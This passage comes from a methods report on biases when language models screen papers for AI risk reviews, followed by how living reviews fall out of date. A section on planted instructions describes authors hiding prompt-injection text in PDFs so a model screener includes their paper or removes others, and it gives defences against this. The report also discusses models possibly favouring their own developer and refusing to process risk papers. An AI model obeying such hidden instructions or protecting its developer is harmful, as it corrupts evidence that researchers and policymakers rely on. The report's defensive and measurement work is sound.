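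Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested this preference on scientific papers, product listings and film summaries. For the papers, they removed the abstracts from 100 articles and had five language models write new ones of about the same length. A model then saw the human abstract and a machine-written one for the same paper, and chose which to include in a literature review. Each pair appeared in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever text comes first. Research assistants made the same choices without knowing who had written each text. The table shows how often people and models chose the machine-written version.

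| Text | Written by | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Product descriptions | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Product descriptions | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

A machine-written abstract might be clearer, in which case people should prefer it too. Only the extent to which models prefer it more often than people do points to a bias. For paper abstracts, that difference was 17 percentage points with GPT-4's text and 11 with GPT-3.5's.

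The human figures are weaker than the models' because only 13 assistants took part, six for each kind of text, and they could say that they had no preference, while the models had to choose. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), the 2024 version of the study, reports that people chose GPT-4's abstract 167 times, the human one 88 times and neither 24 times. Leaving out the undecided cases raises people's preference for GPT-4's abstracts from 60% to 65%, and the same adjustment would probably narrow the gap in the 2025 figures. The 2024 version describes its result for papers as inconclusive, partly because the style of an abstract can be real evidence about the style of the paper.

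As in screening, the models read abstracts and selected papers for a review. But they had to choose between two abstracts of the same paper, which deserved the same decision, and a real screener could have accepted both. Suppose a screener scores each record out of 100, accepts those that score at least 50, and adds three points for model-written prose. The extra points change the decision only for papers that would otherwise score 47 to 49, since a paper that would otherwise score 80 is accepted anyway. A forced choice can reveal the three-point bias, but not how many papers are that close to the cutoff. The bias would matter more if a team asked a model for the 50 best papers, because each paper it moved onto the list would displace another.

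### Machine-written papers in peer review

Studies of peer review test a similar preference on whole papers. For *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and had a program built on two DeepSeek models write a paper on the same keywords as each one. The program predicted its results instead of running experiments, and the team limited the improvements it could report to those in the matching human paper. In a revised version of the study, three newer models reviewed both sets of papers on a scale of 1 to 10, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance.

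| Reviewer | Average score, human papers | Average score, machine papers | Human papers accepted | Machine papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

All three models gave higher average scores to papers with invented results, but human judges more often preferred the human-written papers. Thirteen people with graduate training in computer science compared 15 of the pairs, with two judging each pair. They chose the human-written paper in 56.7% of comparisons and the machine-written one in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

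Those percentages make the human check look more conclusive than it is. They represent 17 choices against 10, and a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time if the judges had no preference. Li's team also selected the 15 pairs in which the models had favoured the machine-written paper most strongly. People were more likely to disagree with the models on those pairs than on the other 85.

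In another of the team's tests, a model rewrote the prose of human papers paragraph by paragraph without changing the reported results. When 40% of the text was rewritten, the papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Some of that gain may reflect clearer writing.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for the same preference in real peer review. They analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine learning conferences, and used word frequencies to estimate which texts a language model had helped to write. At ICLR, reviewers who used a model scored model-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than other reviewers did, and scored the remaining papers 0.25 points higher, a difference of 0.38 points that looks like favouritism.

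Most of the apparent leniency of model-assisted reviews towards model-assisted papers disappeared when Sharma's team compared reviews of the same paper. Among 10,945 papers that had received both model-assisted and unassisted reviews, the difference was 0.10 points (p = 0.058). Model-assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers in general, and model-assisted papers were more often weak.

Suppose reviewers who use a model add 0.5 points to every weak paper and nothing to strong ones. If 80% of model-assisted papers and 40% of other papers are weak, model-assisted papers gain 0.4 points on average and the others gain 0.2. The reviewers appear to favour model-assisted papers by 0.2 points, although they treat papers of equal quality identically.

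The study does not rule out a small preference for model-assisted papers. One regression still found extra generosity of about 0.5 points towards those of medium quality, although the comparison within papers did not confirm it. The reviewers were also people using a model, who could have changed its suggestions. When Sharma's team had GPT-4o write whole reviews, it gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7.

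Leniency towards weak papers cannot fully explain the result in *LLM-REVal*, because it can only narrow the gap between weak and strong papers, not put the weak ones ahead. Either the models favoured something about the machine-written papers, or those papers were better than the small human check suggests.

Neither study tested eligibility decisions, in which a screener judges whether a record fits the criteria rather than scoring the quality of a whole paper as a reviewer does. The results apply more directly when a prompt specifies "important" or "high-quality" studies, because the screener must then judge quality too.

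### Preference for topics and viewpoints

A model may also underrate some subjects, perhaps because its training data covered them less or because its developer trained it to respond positively. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two models score 73,489 articles from 15 life science journals for rigour, originality and significance. For each model, Thelwall split the articles at the median score and checked which words were more common in the higher-scoring half.

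When GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, scored the articles, "virus" appeared in 8.7% of the higher-scoring ones and 3.2% of the others. For "questionnaire", the figures were 1.8% and 5.3%, respectively. This does not prove bias, because the virus studies may have been better. Thelwall had no expert scores that could show whether they were.

Google's Gemma 3 27B gave relatively higher scores to machine learning research than GPT-OSS-120B did. Both models scored the same articles by the same criteria, so at least one of them must have a topic bias, though the study cannot show which. GPT-OSS-120B scored machine learning articles relatively higher when it was given only the title and abstract than when it was given the full text.

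These quality scores were for life science papers, so they are only indirect evidence about AI risk screening. But AI risk reviews also combine technical experiments with surveys of experts and users. A model that scores papers the way GPT-OSS-120B did might exclude more of the surveys if its instructions mention quality.

In *LLM-REVal*, most of the human-written papers that still received low scores after several rounds of revision reported failures or risks, such as bias audits and studies of jailbreak attacks. Li and colleagues therefore paired papers of this kind with papers that proposed new methods and had received the same score from human reviewers. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the papers about failures and risks 0.48 points lower, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them 0.31 points lower.

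Those gaps are larger than the models' average preference for machine-written papers, and they affect the kind of paper a review of AI risk most needs. Li's team speculates that training models to give positive responses causes the gaps. In screening, however, a focus on risk is a reason to include a paper, so the bias might shrink or disappear if the criteria cover only the paper's subject.

Models may also be biased in favour of AI as a field. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models to estimate salaries from job details. Changing only the job title, from an ordinary one to an AI-related one, raised the estimates by about 10%. In the real data, the AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than matched non-AI jobs. All 11 models overestimated salaries more for AI jobs than for other jobs.

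It is unclear how this would affect a review of AI risk. A model that overrates AI might give too little credit to papers that criticise AI, or too much to papers that warn about very capable systems, because it finds those warnings more plausible. Salary estimates cannot show which of these would happen.

### Reviews built on different selections

In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) traced how selection affected the finished text. They collected 280 papers on how food systems change. Two researchers rated every paper and agreed on the 31 most relevant, and Claude's ratings produced another list of 31. Only six papers were on both lists. Two random selections of 31 would share 3.4 papers on average, so the agreement was not much better than chance.

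Claude then used the same prompt to write a review from each list. The review based on Claude's own selection was mainstream, technocratic and politically neutral, while the one based on the researchers' selection was critical and paid more attention to power. The team had not asked for either outlook.

This is a qualitative study of one topic, and the researchers who compared the reviews had also chosen one of the lists. They wanted to cover political economy and the struggle over rules in the food sector, so the critical outlook may reflect their interests as much as any bias in Claude. The review based on their list also left out 11 of the 31 papers. Choosing the most relevant papers from a set of relevant ones is harder than judging eligibility, and the two researchers had only fair agreement across the 280 papers (kappa 0.31).

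An AI risk review would face the same problem if it used a model to shorten a long list of papers. A selection of benchmark papers and a selection of papers on corporate power could both cover "AI risk" but lead to very different conclusions.

Bias can enter even earlier if a team asks a model to suggest papers. Lahlou's team did this with several models and warns that they rely on material available online, which tends to leave out books, older work and papers behind paywalls. The team won't screen papers that the model doesn't suggest, so a review of AI risk could miss early theoretical work published in books. Suggestions may also favour prominent authors. Thelwall cites an earlier study in which a model gave higher scores to highly cited articles and to those by authors from large Western countries, though that study could not establish whether the scores were biased.

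### Preference for a model's own text

Self-preference can mean that a model favors model-written text in general or its own text in particular. Review teams could offset the narrower bias by using a second company's model, but not the general one. The Laurito experiment can distinguish the two because the same five models wrote the texts and chose between them.

Żatuchin used the experiment's public data to do this. The analysis breaks down how often a model chose a machine-written text over the human one:

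share chosen = overall average + writer effect + selector effect + own-model premium

The writer effect is the tendency of all the models to select one model's text, and the selector effect is one model's tendency to select machine-written text in general. The own-model premium applies only when the writer and the selector are the same model. If the data include every combination of writer and selector, the premium equals the average selection share when the two are the same model minus the average share for all other combinations.

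Suppose model A chooses its own text 80% of the time and model B's text 60% of the time, while model B chooses its own text 62% of the time and A's text 78%. B chooses A's text nearly as often as A does, although A's rates alone seem to show a strong preference for its own text. On average, the models choose their own text 71% of the time and the other model's text 69% of the time, so the premium for their own text is only two percentage points.

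For the paper abstracts, the models chose their own text 60.5% of the time and the other models' text 61.5% of the time, a difference of −1.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.6 to 2.7). Across papers, products and films, the difference was 1.9 points (−0.8 to 4.6). The test on abstracts had an 88% chance of detecting a five-point difference in favor of the models' own text, so a large one is unlikely, but the test could have missed a difference of two or three points.

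Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business. Anyone can recalculate the results from the original team's public counts. But all five models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found that eight newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen clearly preferred their own answers. Each model answered 620 questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written each one. For each answer, the team subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. Writing good answers does not raise a model's score on this measure, because all the judges rank the same text.

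All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The team had not finished checking the rankings against doctors' judgements.

The two results may differ because of what the models wrote. In the Laurito experiment, every abstract described the same finished paper. In Ansari's, each model answered from its own medical knowledge, so a judge may have ranked its own answer first because the content matched that knowledge, rather than because of the style. Żatuchin makes this point about a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models read passages that they or other models had written from memory. The own-model premium in that experiment was 14.8 points.

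Most abstracts polished with a model report the authors' own findings, so they are more like those in the Laurito experiment. Ansari's results may be a better guide to papers whose ideas and arguments also come from a model, and such papers are likely to become more common.

Models differ in whether they prefer their own text. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models compare their own answers with others of similar quality. Eight favoured their own, nine favoured the others, and three showed almost no preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers most strongly. Two further models determined which answers were of similar quality, so any preferences they shared with some of the 20 models could have affected the results.

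### Favour towards a developer

Models from one company may share a style or a view of what makes a good answer. Ansari's team found that judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, but this figure includes judges' rankings of their own answers. Żatuchin, Awuni and colleagues left those out and still found that judges favoured models from the same family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

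These experiments all concern who wrote a text. In a review of AI risk, it also matters whose product the text criticises. A developer chooses its model's training data and rewards some responses over others, so the model could come to favour the company without anyone intending it. It might then reject a paper on its developer's safety failures as weak or off topic, or treat the company's own system card as unusually reliable. The experiments by Laurito's, Ansari's and Yang's teams did not test for this.

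Safety training could also cause a review to lose papers, because a model may refuse to process an abstract on pathogens, cyberattacks or jailbreaks. Software that keeps only records marked "include" would then drop the paper without any assessment of its relevance. Even a few such losses could matter on a topic like biological risk, where Silva found very few conference papers.

Refusals can also make recall look better than it is. Suppose a model accepts 80 of 100 relevant papers, rejects five and gives no usable answer for 15. Its recall is 80%, but the team would calculate 94% if it left out the unanswered records. Unusable answers can be common for ordinary reasons too. In the film experiment by Laurito's team, GPT-3.5 made no valid choice in 108 to 142 of every 500 trials. The team's percentages exclude these trials, which is reasonable for measuring a preference but not for measuring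 recall.

### Planted instructions

A language-model screener receives the team's instructions and the author's text as one input, and may not distinguish between them. An author could exploit this by adding a note to automated readers saying that the paper meets all the criteria, a technique called prompt injection. Sharma and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which such attacks on model reviewers succeeded.

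The danger depends on the stage of screening. Anyone who reads the record can see an instruction to the model in the abstract, but an author can hide one in a full-text PDF, in white or tiny letters that people overlook and software extracts. In either case, the model will probably include the author's own paper by mistake, which a person can correct after reading it.

Planted text could remove other people's papers from the review if the software sends many records to the model in one request, because an instruction in one record might affect decisions on the rest. It could also remove them if the model selects a fixed number of papers.

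If models prefer the same kinds of prose, an author can influence what they select without planting an instruction. Żatuchin cites a study by Wu and colleagues of the kinds of web content that Gemini, GPT and Claude prefer. All three shared between 79% and 84% of the preferences, so a text written to suit one model would probably suit the others. Authors could write a paper's abstract this way without breaking any rule.

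### A paired-abstract experiment

None of these experiments had a model apply inclusion criteria to AI risk records, so they are indirect evidence about screening. A direct test could use the paired abstracts from the Laurito experiment but ask the model to decide on each abstract separately.

Researchers would start with, say, 200 papers that experts had judged eligible after reading the full text. Each paper would have one abstract written by a person and one written by a model, and the two would state the same facts at about the same length. Abstracts from before late 2022 are almost certainly human-written, but a model may have seen them in training. Newer abstracts may have been written with AI help. Researchers could avoid both problems by writing new abstracts of recent papers themselves, without AI.

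The screener would see one abstract at a time, with the review's actual criteria, and answer include or exclude. Papers that it accepts or rejects in both versions show no effect of style, so the bias depends on the others:

bias = (accepted only with the model's abstract − accepted only with the human abstract) ÷ all eligible papers

If the screener accepted 20 of the 200 eligible papers only with the model's abstract and eight only with the human one, the bias would be six percentage points of recall (12/200). A difference that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. People should judge the same abstracts, each seeing only one version of a paper, to show how much of the difference comes from clearer writing. The researchers should also include ineligible papers, because a screener that accepts everything would show no bias.

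The same design can test whether models favour their own developers. The researchers would take abstracts that report a safety failure and change only the names of the company and its model. Suppose company A's model accepts 80% of the abstracts that name A and 88% of those that name B, while company B's model accepts 85% of those that name A and 84% of those that name B. A's model then accepts abstracts about its own developer 8 percentage points less often than abstracts about the other company, and B's model does so 1 point less often. The average of the two, 4.5 points, measures how much the models favour their own developers. Averaging cancels out any tendency the models share to accept papers about one company more often.

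Further versions could add a planted instruction, or present the same finding as a failure in one abstract and as a new testing method in another. The researchers should count refusals as a separate outcome.

### Human employers, funders and convictions

Human reviewers are not neutral either. A person screening AI risk papers may work for a developer, depend on a funder that considers the risk urgent, or have publicly argued that the risk is exaggerated. People also have topic preferences. Thelwall cites an earlier study of 122,331 articles, in which experts in the UK's national research assessment tended to give lower scores to qualitative and education research.

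Human selection is also biased, but that does not show that replacing people with a model is harmless. Several reviewers with different employers and convictions may notice one another's omissions, while a single model has the same biases on every record. If many review teams use that model, their reviews will share its omissions. Thelwall makes a similar argument about research assessment.

Human screeners can declare a conflict of interest or leave a decision to a colleague. A model has no comparable knowledge of its own biases, but researchers can measure them more easily than a person's. They can test a model on hundreds of altered abstracts in an afternoon. That many would exhaust a human screener, who might also guess the purpose of the test.

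### Remedies

Using models from several developers should help counter a bias towards one model's text or one company's interests. The team should keep any paper that at least one model accepts, because a majority vote among three models could exclude a relevant paper that only one accepted.

Using models from different companies does much less to counter a preference that the models share. All five models in the Laurito experiment chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time, and all three reviewers in *LLM-REVal* gave lower scores to papers on failures and risks. Agreement between models from different companies is therefore weak evidence that a decision is unbiased.

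Hiding author names takes little work and may reduce the influence of prestige, but it leaves most self-preference in place. The judges in Ansari's study favoured their own answers even with the writers' names hidden. When the team showed the names for 200 questions, this preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Removing author names from an AI risk paper also leaves the names of the tested models in the abstract. A review team could replace these with neutral labels, unless its criteria depend on which systems a study covers.

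Rewriting every abstract in one style addresses the preference for model-written prose more directly. Żatuchin cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. But the rewriting model may drop a detail that makes a paper eligible, or soften a critical finding. A team that uses this method should screen both the original and rewritten abstracts and keep a paper if either one passes.

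More structured questions may also help. Yang and colleagues had models compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority verdict. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% among the models with a strong bias. The equivalent in screening is to ask about each criterion separately, though this slightly lowered recall in the software engineering benchmark. It is probably safer to leave words such as "important" and "rigorous" out of the screening prompt and have people judge quality later.

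To guard against planted instructions, the software should send the model one record per request, compare the text extracted from a PDF with what is visible on the page, and flag any passage addressed to an automated reader. The software should also pass refusals and other unusable answers to a person instead of counting them as exclusions.

Human review of exclusions is the most general remedy because it can recover a paper rejected for any reason. Reviewers should make their own decision on each paper before seeing the model's verdict or reasons. They should also choose exclusions to test for particular biases, since a random sample can easily miss a small group of papers.

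Suppose a model has excluded 3,000 records, including 60 on deception by AI systems, and 20 of those 60 were relevant. A random sample of 300 exclusions would contain two of the 20 on average, and would contain none about 12% of the time. Reading all 60 would take one person about an hour and could recover all 20. The team can find groups like this by searching the exclusions for keywords such as neglected topics, survey methods and the names of the major developers, although this will miss papers that use unfamiliar terms.

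## Keeping a living review up to date

A review team has to repeat its search and screening every time it updates the review. The review starts to go out of date on the day of the search, as new studies appear, and this happens faster in a fast-growing field. Most teams that have promised a living review have had trouble keeping up.

### One update cycle

Cochrane's review of e-cigarettes for quitting smoking is one of the better-maintained living reviews. Its team had run 30 monthly searches and published three full updates when Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review*, described how they work:

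1. **Search.** On the first working day of the month, automated searches return the records added since the last run. The team logs how many came from each database.
2. **Remove duplicates.** Software discards repeated records, and the team groups papers that report on the same study.
3. **Screen.** Two people independently judge the titles, abstracts and full texts. The team screens each month's results within a week.
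4. **Extract.** Two people independently record the data from each new study, and the team assesses its risk of bias.
5. **Decide whether the conclusions change.** The team considers whether the evidence since the last version would alter a finding or its certainty, or add a new population, treatment, comparison or outcome.
6. **Publish.** If so, the team aims to publish a new version within three months of the search. Otherwise it lists the new studies online and waits for the next search.

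Monthly searches continue while the team prepares a new version. If a search finds evidence that would change a main conclusion again, the team halts publication to include it.

Two of these steps would be harder for AI risk. The same experiment may appear as a preprint, a conference paper and a company blog post, each with a different title, so removing duplicates takes more judgement. It is also harder to decide whether a conclusion has changed without a pooled estimate. A team could write its own triggers for reconsidering a conclusion, such as the first report of a harm outside the laboratory. The AI Risk Repository relies on recommendations instead of repeated searches.

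### Where machines help

Song, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI*, found 24 studies that used or developed software tools for living reviews. The studies covered 34 tools, some of which supported more than one step of a review.

| Step | Tools |
|---|---|
| Searching and screening | 18 |
| Extracting data and judging risk of bias | 20 |
| Synthesis and analysis | 10 |
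| Publishing the update | 1 |

The count includes ordinary software such as the reference manager EndNote. The one tool for publication, RobotReviewer LIVE, covered all four steps.

Nine of the studies reported recall, averaging 96%. That average weights every study equally, uses the midpoint where a study reported a range, and includes one study of data extraction. Precision ranged from 0.2% to 100%. Only three studies measured efficiency, and in one, a tool cut the time to screen an abstract by 46%.

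Song's team ended the search for its review on 2 April 2025, so the review missed newer language-model systems such as otto-SR. Language models can also draft the text of an update, but faster screening and writing do not shorten the wait for journal publication. The review was published in 2026 as the first version of a living review, at least nine months after the search.

### Cochrane's 25 COVID-19 reviews

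*Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* gives the most detailed record of what happens to living reviews. It followed 25 of them to June 2023. Thirteen teams never updated their review, eight updated it once and four more than once. Six teams had promised updates every four to six months, but only one kept to its schedule. Twenty of the 25 reviews were still labelled "living".

To measure how up to date the reviews were, the researchers checked 16 reviews of treatment or prevention, all still labelled as living, against a list of randomised trials that Australian guideline developers had kept current. The list contained 241 trials that fitted the reviews' criteria. The review teams had included 118 of these or listed them as excluded, four were awaiting assessment, and 119 were unaccounted for.

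Together, the 16 reviews included about 49% of the relevant trials (118 of 241), or 51% counting the four trials awaiting assessment. Fifteen of the reviews were missing at least one trial.

Nearly all the missing trials were too new for the latest version. Sixty-nine came out after the review did, and another 49 between its submission and its publication. Only one, a preprint with 64 participants, was available before the search, so better searches would have added just that trial. Up-to-date versions could have added the other 118. The comparison is a weak test of screening errors, because trials that a team had wrongly excluded did not count as missing.

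AI risk reviews probably won't find such a high share of the studies available when they search, because these studies are harder to identify than randomised trials.

### How delays add up

The Cochrane teams took a median of 152 days from search to publication. Teams that updated their reviews usually published the new version about 410 days after the previous one. Someone who read a review just before its replacement appeared would have been relying on a search about 562 days old.

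Such delays would matter more in AI safety. In the LessWrong count of conference papers, three quarters of those published since 2019 are from 2025 or 2026, so the total has roughly doubled each year. If that continues, a review with a perfect search will have a currency (the share of existing papers it covers) of 2^(−t), where *t* is the age of the search in years.

| When someone reads the review | Age of the search | Currency |
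|---|---|---|
| On the day of publication | 152 days | 75% |
| Halfway to the next version | 357 days | 51% |
| Just before the next version | 562 days | 34% |

This is a rough guide, because the two medians come from different sets of versions. It also describes only teams that published a next version, and about half of Cochrane's COVID-19 teams never did.

### Why the updates stopped

The researchers interviewed six authors who had worked on 14 of the 25 reviews. The authors described four main problems:

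- **Screening load.** The number of search results was a burden, especially for reviews of diagnostic tests, where weak studies multiplied faster than good ones.
- **Lost funding.** Some teams continued with money from their own institutions, and the review became one task among many. Others retired their reviews.
- **Waning commitment.** As the emergency passed, people returned to their normal work, and clinicians found it particularly hard to make time.
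- **Editorial delay.** One author said that by the time an update came out, it was out of date and the team was already working on the next.

The publication dates support the complaint about editorial delay. Cochrane published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months. All 13 submitted later took longer than that, and ten of them took more than six months. The study links the change to a reorganisation of Cochrane's editorial process. The evidence for the other three causes comes mainly from interviews with six authors, which are too few to show which cause mattered most.

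A review without updates may still be maintained. Many teams had promised a new version only if the conclusions changed, and most authors interviewed believed their conclusions still held. But of the 20 reviews still labelled as living, only one gave readers a way to see studies found after publication. Readers of the other 19 could not tell whether the team was still checking the evidence every month or had stopped.

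The pandemic may have made these problems worse, since interest in COVID-19 faded quickly. Interest in AI risk may last longer, but reviews of the subject also depend on grants, volunteers and journals.

### Missed schedules and missing retirement notices

Other surveys found similar problems. Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, counted 97 living reviews on COVID-19 and found that only 34 teams had published an update. Seven of the nine reviews first published in the first half of 2020 had an update, compared with seven of the 22 first published in the first half of 2021, although the later teams had had well over a year to publish one. No team had clearly said that its review was over.

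*Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)* reports a broader survey of 76 living reviews published up to April 2021, mostly in medicine and public health. Only 33 gave a fixed schedule for updates, with a median planned interval of three months.

The survey's protocol, *Methods of conduct and reporting of living systematic reviews*, uses a generous test of whether a review is still living. A review fails if its authors say it is no longer living, or if they publish no update for three times the planned interval. A team that plans two updates a year could therefore go 18 months without one before its review failed the test.

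Even so, *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* reports that 42% of the reviews that could be tested had gone past this limit. That is only eight of 19 reviews, because testing required both a planned interval and at least one update. Teams that kept publishing were usually close to schedule, with a median interval 12% longer than planned. None of the 76 reviews had a retirement notice in its latest version.

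An extension of the survey added 92 reviews, for a total of 168. It again found that teams varied greatly in when they updated their reviews, and recommended that they set out more explicit plans in advance.

### Monthly workload

The work needed to maintain a living review varies widely. *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews* (Millard, Synnot and colleagues, 2019) followed six pilot teams for up to ten months. Each month, the teams screened three to 300 records, and their authors spent five minutes to 32 hours on the work. Information specialists on the Cochrane teams spent another 30 minutes to six hours. Only one team formally republished its review during the pilot, so most of these figures leave out the work of producing a new version.

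Heron's team had a much larger workload in its review of COVID-19 infections without symptoms. Its first search, in March 2020, returned 89 records, and the one in February 2021 returned 4,213. Much of that increase came from the gap of almost eight months before the February search, but the number of new records per month also rose, from about 270 in spring 2020 to about 600 in the first half of 2021.

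If two people each spend a minute judging every record, 600 records a month take about 20 hours, and a backlog of 4,213 takes 140 hours. The core team of seven could not keep up, so it recruited 20 volunteers, who each agreed to at least three hours a month. An AI risk team should expect similar growth and probably needs to plan for more screeners or automation before the first update.

### When the vocabulary changes

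A team can update its review on schedule and still miss studies because its methods no longer suit the literature. When researchers adopt a new term, an old query can fail to retrieve papers that use it, and a ranking model trained on old labels can give the term no weight, as in the earlier example of sandbagging.

An information specialist on the e-cigarette team regularly checks the query for missing terms, and the team's screeners report new terms they notice. PRISMA-LSR cites a review of COVID-19 treatments whose authors revised their whole search in early 2021 after two databases introduced new index terms.

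Screeners can notice new terms only in papers the query has retrieved. To detect other new terms, a team can collect relevant papers from other sources, such as reference lists and expert recommendations, and check whether its query and model would have found them. Suppose the system found 19 of 20 such papers last year and 14 of 20 this year. A difference that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so it does not prove that recall has fallen. But reading the six missed papers takes little time, and a new term shared among them would explain why the system missed them.

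The team should also sample the newest rejected records separately from the older ones, but it should not draw strong conclusions from one batch. In the living review where GPT-4o found every included study, its agreement with people's decisions to keep an abstract still ranged from 58% to 100% across updates.

### When the model changes

Companies retire old language models, so a team that relies on one may have to switch to a new version partway through a review. The new version may screen papers less well. Judging by the software engineering benchmark, a team that replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.5 would miss many more relevant papers. It would have fewer papers to read each month and could easily mistake the loss for greater precision.

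Before switching, a team can detect the change by running both versions on a fixed set of records that people have already judged. It should compare the two versions' decisions paper by paper, because totals can hide differences. Suppose the old version accepts 90 of 100 relevant papers and the new one accepts 88. The new version may have gained six papers and lost eight, and all eight could be about the same risk.

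Running the old version twice shows how much its answers vary when the model hasn't changed. Repeating the test every month can reveal changes the company has not announced. The team should also keep adding recent papers to the set, since a new model's training data may include the older ones, possibly along with the published review that lists them.

Switching models can also make the screening inconsistent. If a stricter model screens only the new records, papers on some risk may seem to become rarer when only the screening has changed. The team can avoid this by having the new model screen the old records too and asking a person to check every decision that changes.

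### When a source closes

Databases can close or stop adding records. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran an early database of COVID-19 papers, a good source of preprints, but discontinued it in mid-2020. A World Health Organization database later covered the same material. Heron's team relied on its own database, which combined several sources and ran only from March 2020 to March 2022.

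If the software treats a failed search as an empty one, a source that has closed looks the same as one with no new papers that month. Logging the number of records from each source, as the e-cigarette team does, makes a sudden drop easy to see. If a source usually returns about 100 records a month, chance alone would seldom bring the count below 70, although the timing of conferences might. A review team can also test each source every month by searching for a paper known to be in it.

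Other sources may not fill the gap. When three groups combined their searches for trials of long COVID treatments, they found that only about a quarter of the trials had appeared in all three searches. AI risk reviews may be even more likely to miss evidence, because some of it exists only on one company's website.

### Why repeated analysis raises false positives

Each update gives a team another chance to mistake a random fluctuation for a real effect. Suppose a treatment has no effect, and a team tests the pooled result at the 5% level in each of five updates. If every update adds the same amount of data, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. It would be 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) if the tests were independent, but each analysis includes the data from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree.

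Sequential methods keep the total risk at 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each analysis. The table shows one set of thresholds, which the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming devised for clinical trials.

| Analysis | Risk of a false positive so far, testing at 0.05 each time | O'Brien–Fleming threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.008 |
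| 4 | 13% | 0.023 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.041 |

These thresholds are strict at first, when there is little data, and end close to the usual 0.05. For example, a team would not declare an effect if *p* were 0.02 at the second analysis.

Trial sequential analysis, the most common method for living reviews, applies the same idea to a pooled estimate. The team calculates how many participants it would need for a firm answer, allowing for differences between studies. At each update, it sets the threshold according to the share of that number reached so far. This method and the related sequential meta-analysis also reduce the risk of missing a real effect.

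Teams do not always need these corrections. Simmonds, Salanti and colleagues (2017) write in *Living systematic reviews* that standard meta-analysis may be enough if a review only presents the best current evidence and its authors know that the results may change. They advise more caution when people use the review to make decisions. Correction matters most when a significant result would lead to an action, such as making a new recommendation or ending the review. Heron's team adds that decisions seldom depend on statistical significance alone.

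Much AI risk research has no common effect to pool, so this problem will arise less often than in medicine. But it could arise in a living review that pooled experiments on whether a safety method reduces harmful answers, especially if a developer or regulator planned to act on the first significant result.

More data may not bring a clearer answer. In Heron's review, the differences between studies grew with each update, and the team eventually replaced its single pooled estimate with a range of values that a future study might find. The same could happen with AI experiments, because each update would add results from new models that may behave differently from the old ones.

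### What PRISMA-LSR asks authors to report

PRISMA-LSR, published in 2024, adds four items to the main PRISMA checklist:

- **L1, the plan for updates:** how often the team will search and carry out the other steps, what would trigger an earlier update, and when the review will end.
- **L2, changes to the methods:** what has changed since the last version and why, and whether the team applied the changes to studies it had already included.
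- **L3, changes to the results:** which studies are new, which have become eligible or ineligible, and any other important difference.
- **L4, authors:** who worked on each version and what they did.

Authors should put "living" in the title and number each version. Between versions, they should publish a dated status notice with the date of the last search, a list of newly found eligible studies and the due date of the next version. If they have retired the review, they should state this in the notice and give the reason, such as conclusive evidence, a topic that no longer matters to decision-makers, or a lack of resources.

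Earlier reviews show why these items are needed. *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews* (Kahale, Elkhoury and colleagues, 2022) examined 184 updates from the survey of 76 living reviews. Of these updates, 42 had no figures for their search results, and another 47 had figures for the latest update only. Without these figures, readers cannot see whether a source has stopped producing records or whether the share of accepted records has suddenly changed.

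PRISMA-LSR has no item on the use of AI, on the grounds that the issue is not specific to living reviews, but item L2 covers introducing machine learning partway through a review. Changing the model version should also count as a change of method, although the checklist does not mention it.

The most useful part of L2 for a machine-assisted review may be reporting whether the team applied a change to earlier studies. PRISMA-LSR's developers looked for a published example to include in their guidance and found none. The item also covers only studies already in the review. A team that changes its screener should report whether it rechecked the records the old one rejected, since any studies the old screener missed would be among them.

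## When missed studies change a review's conclusions

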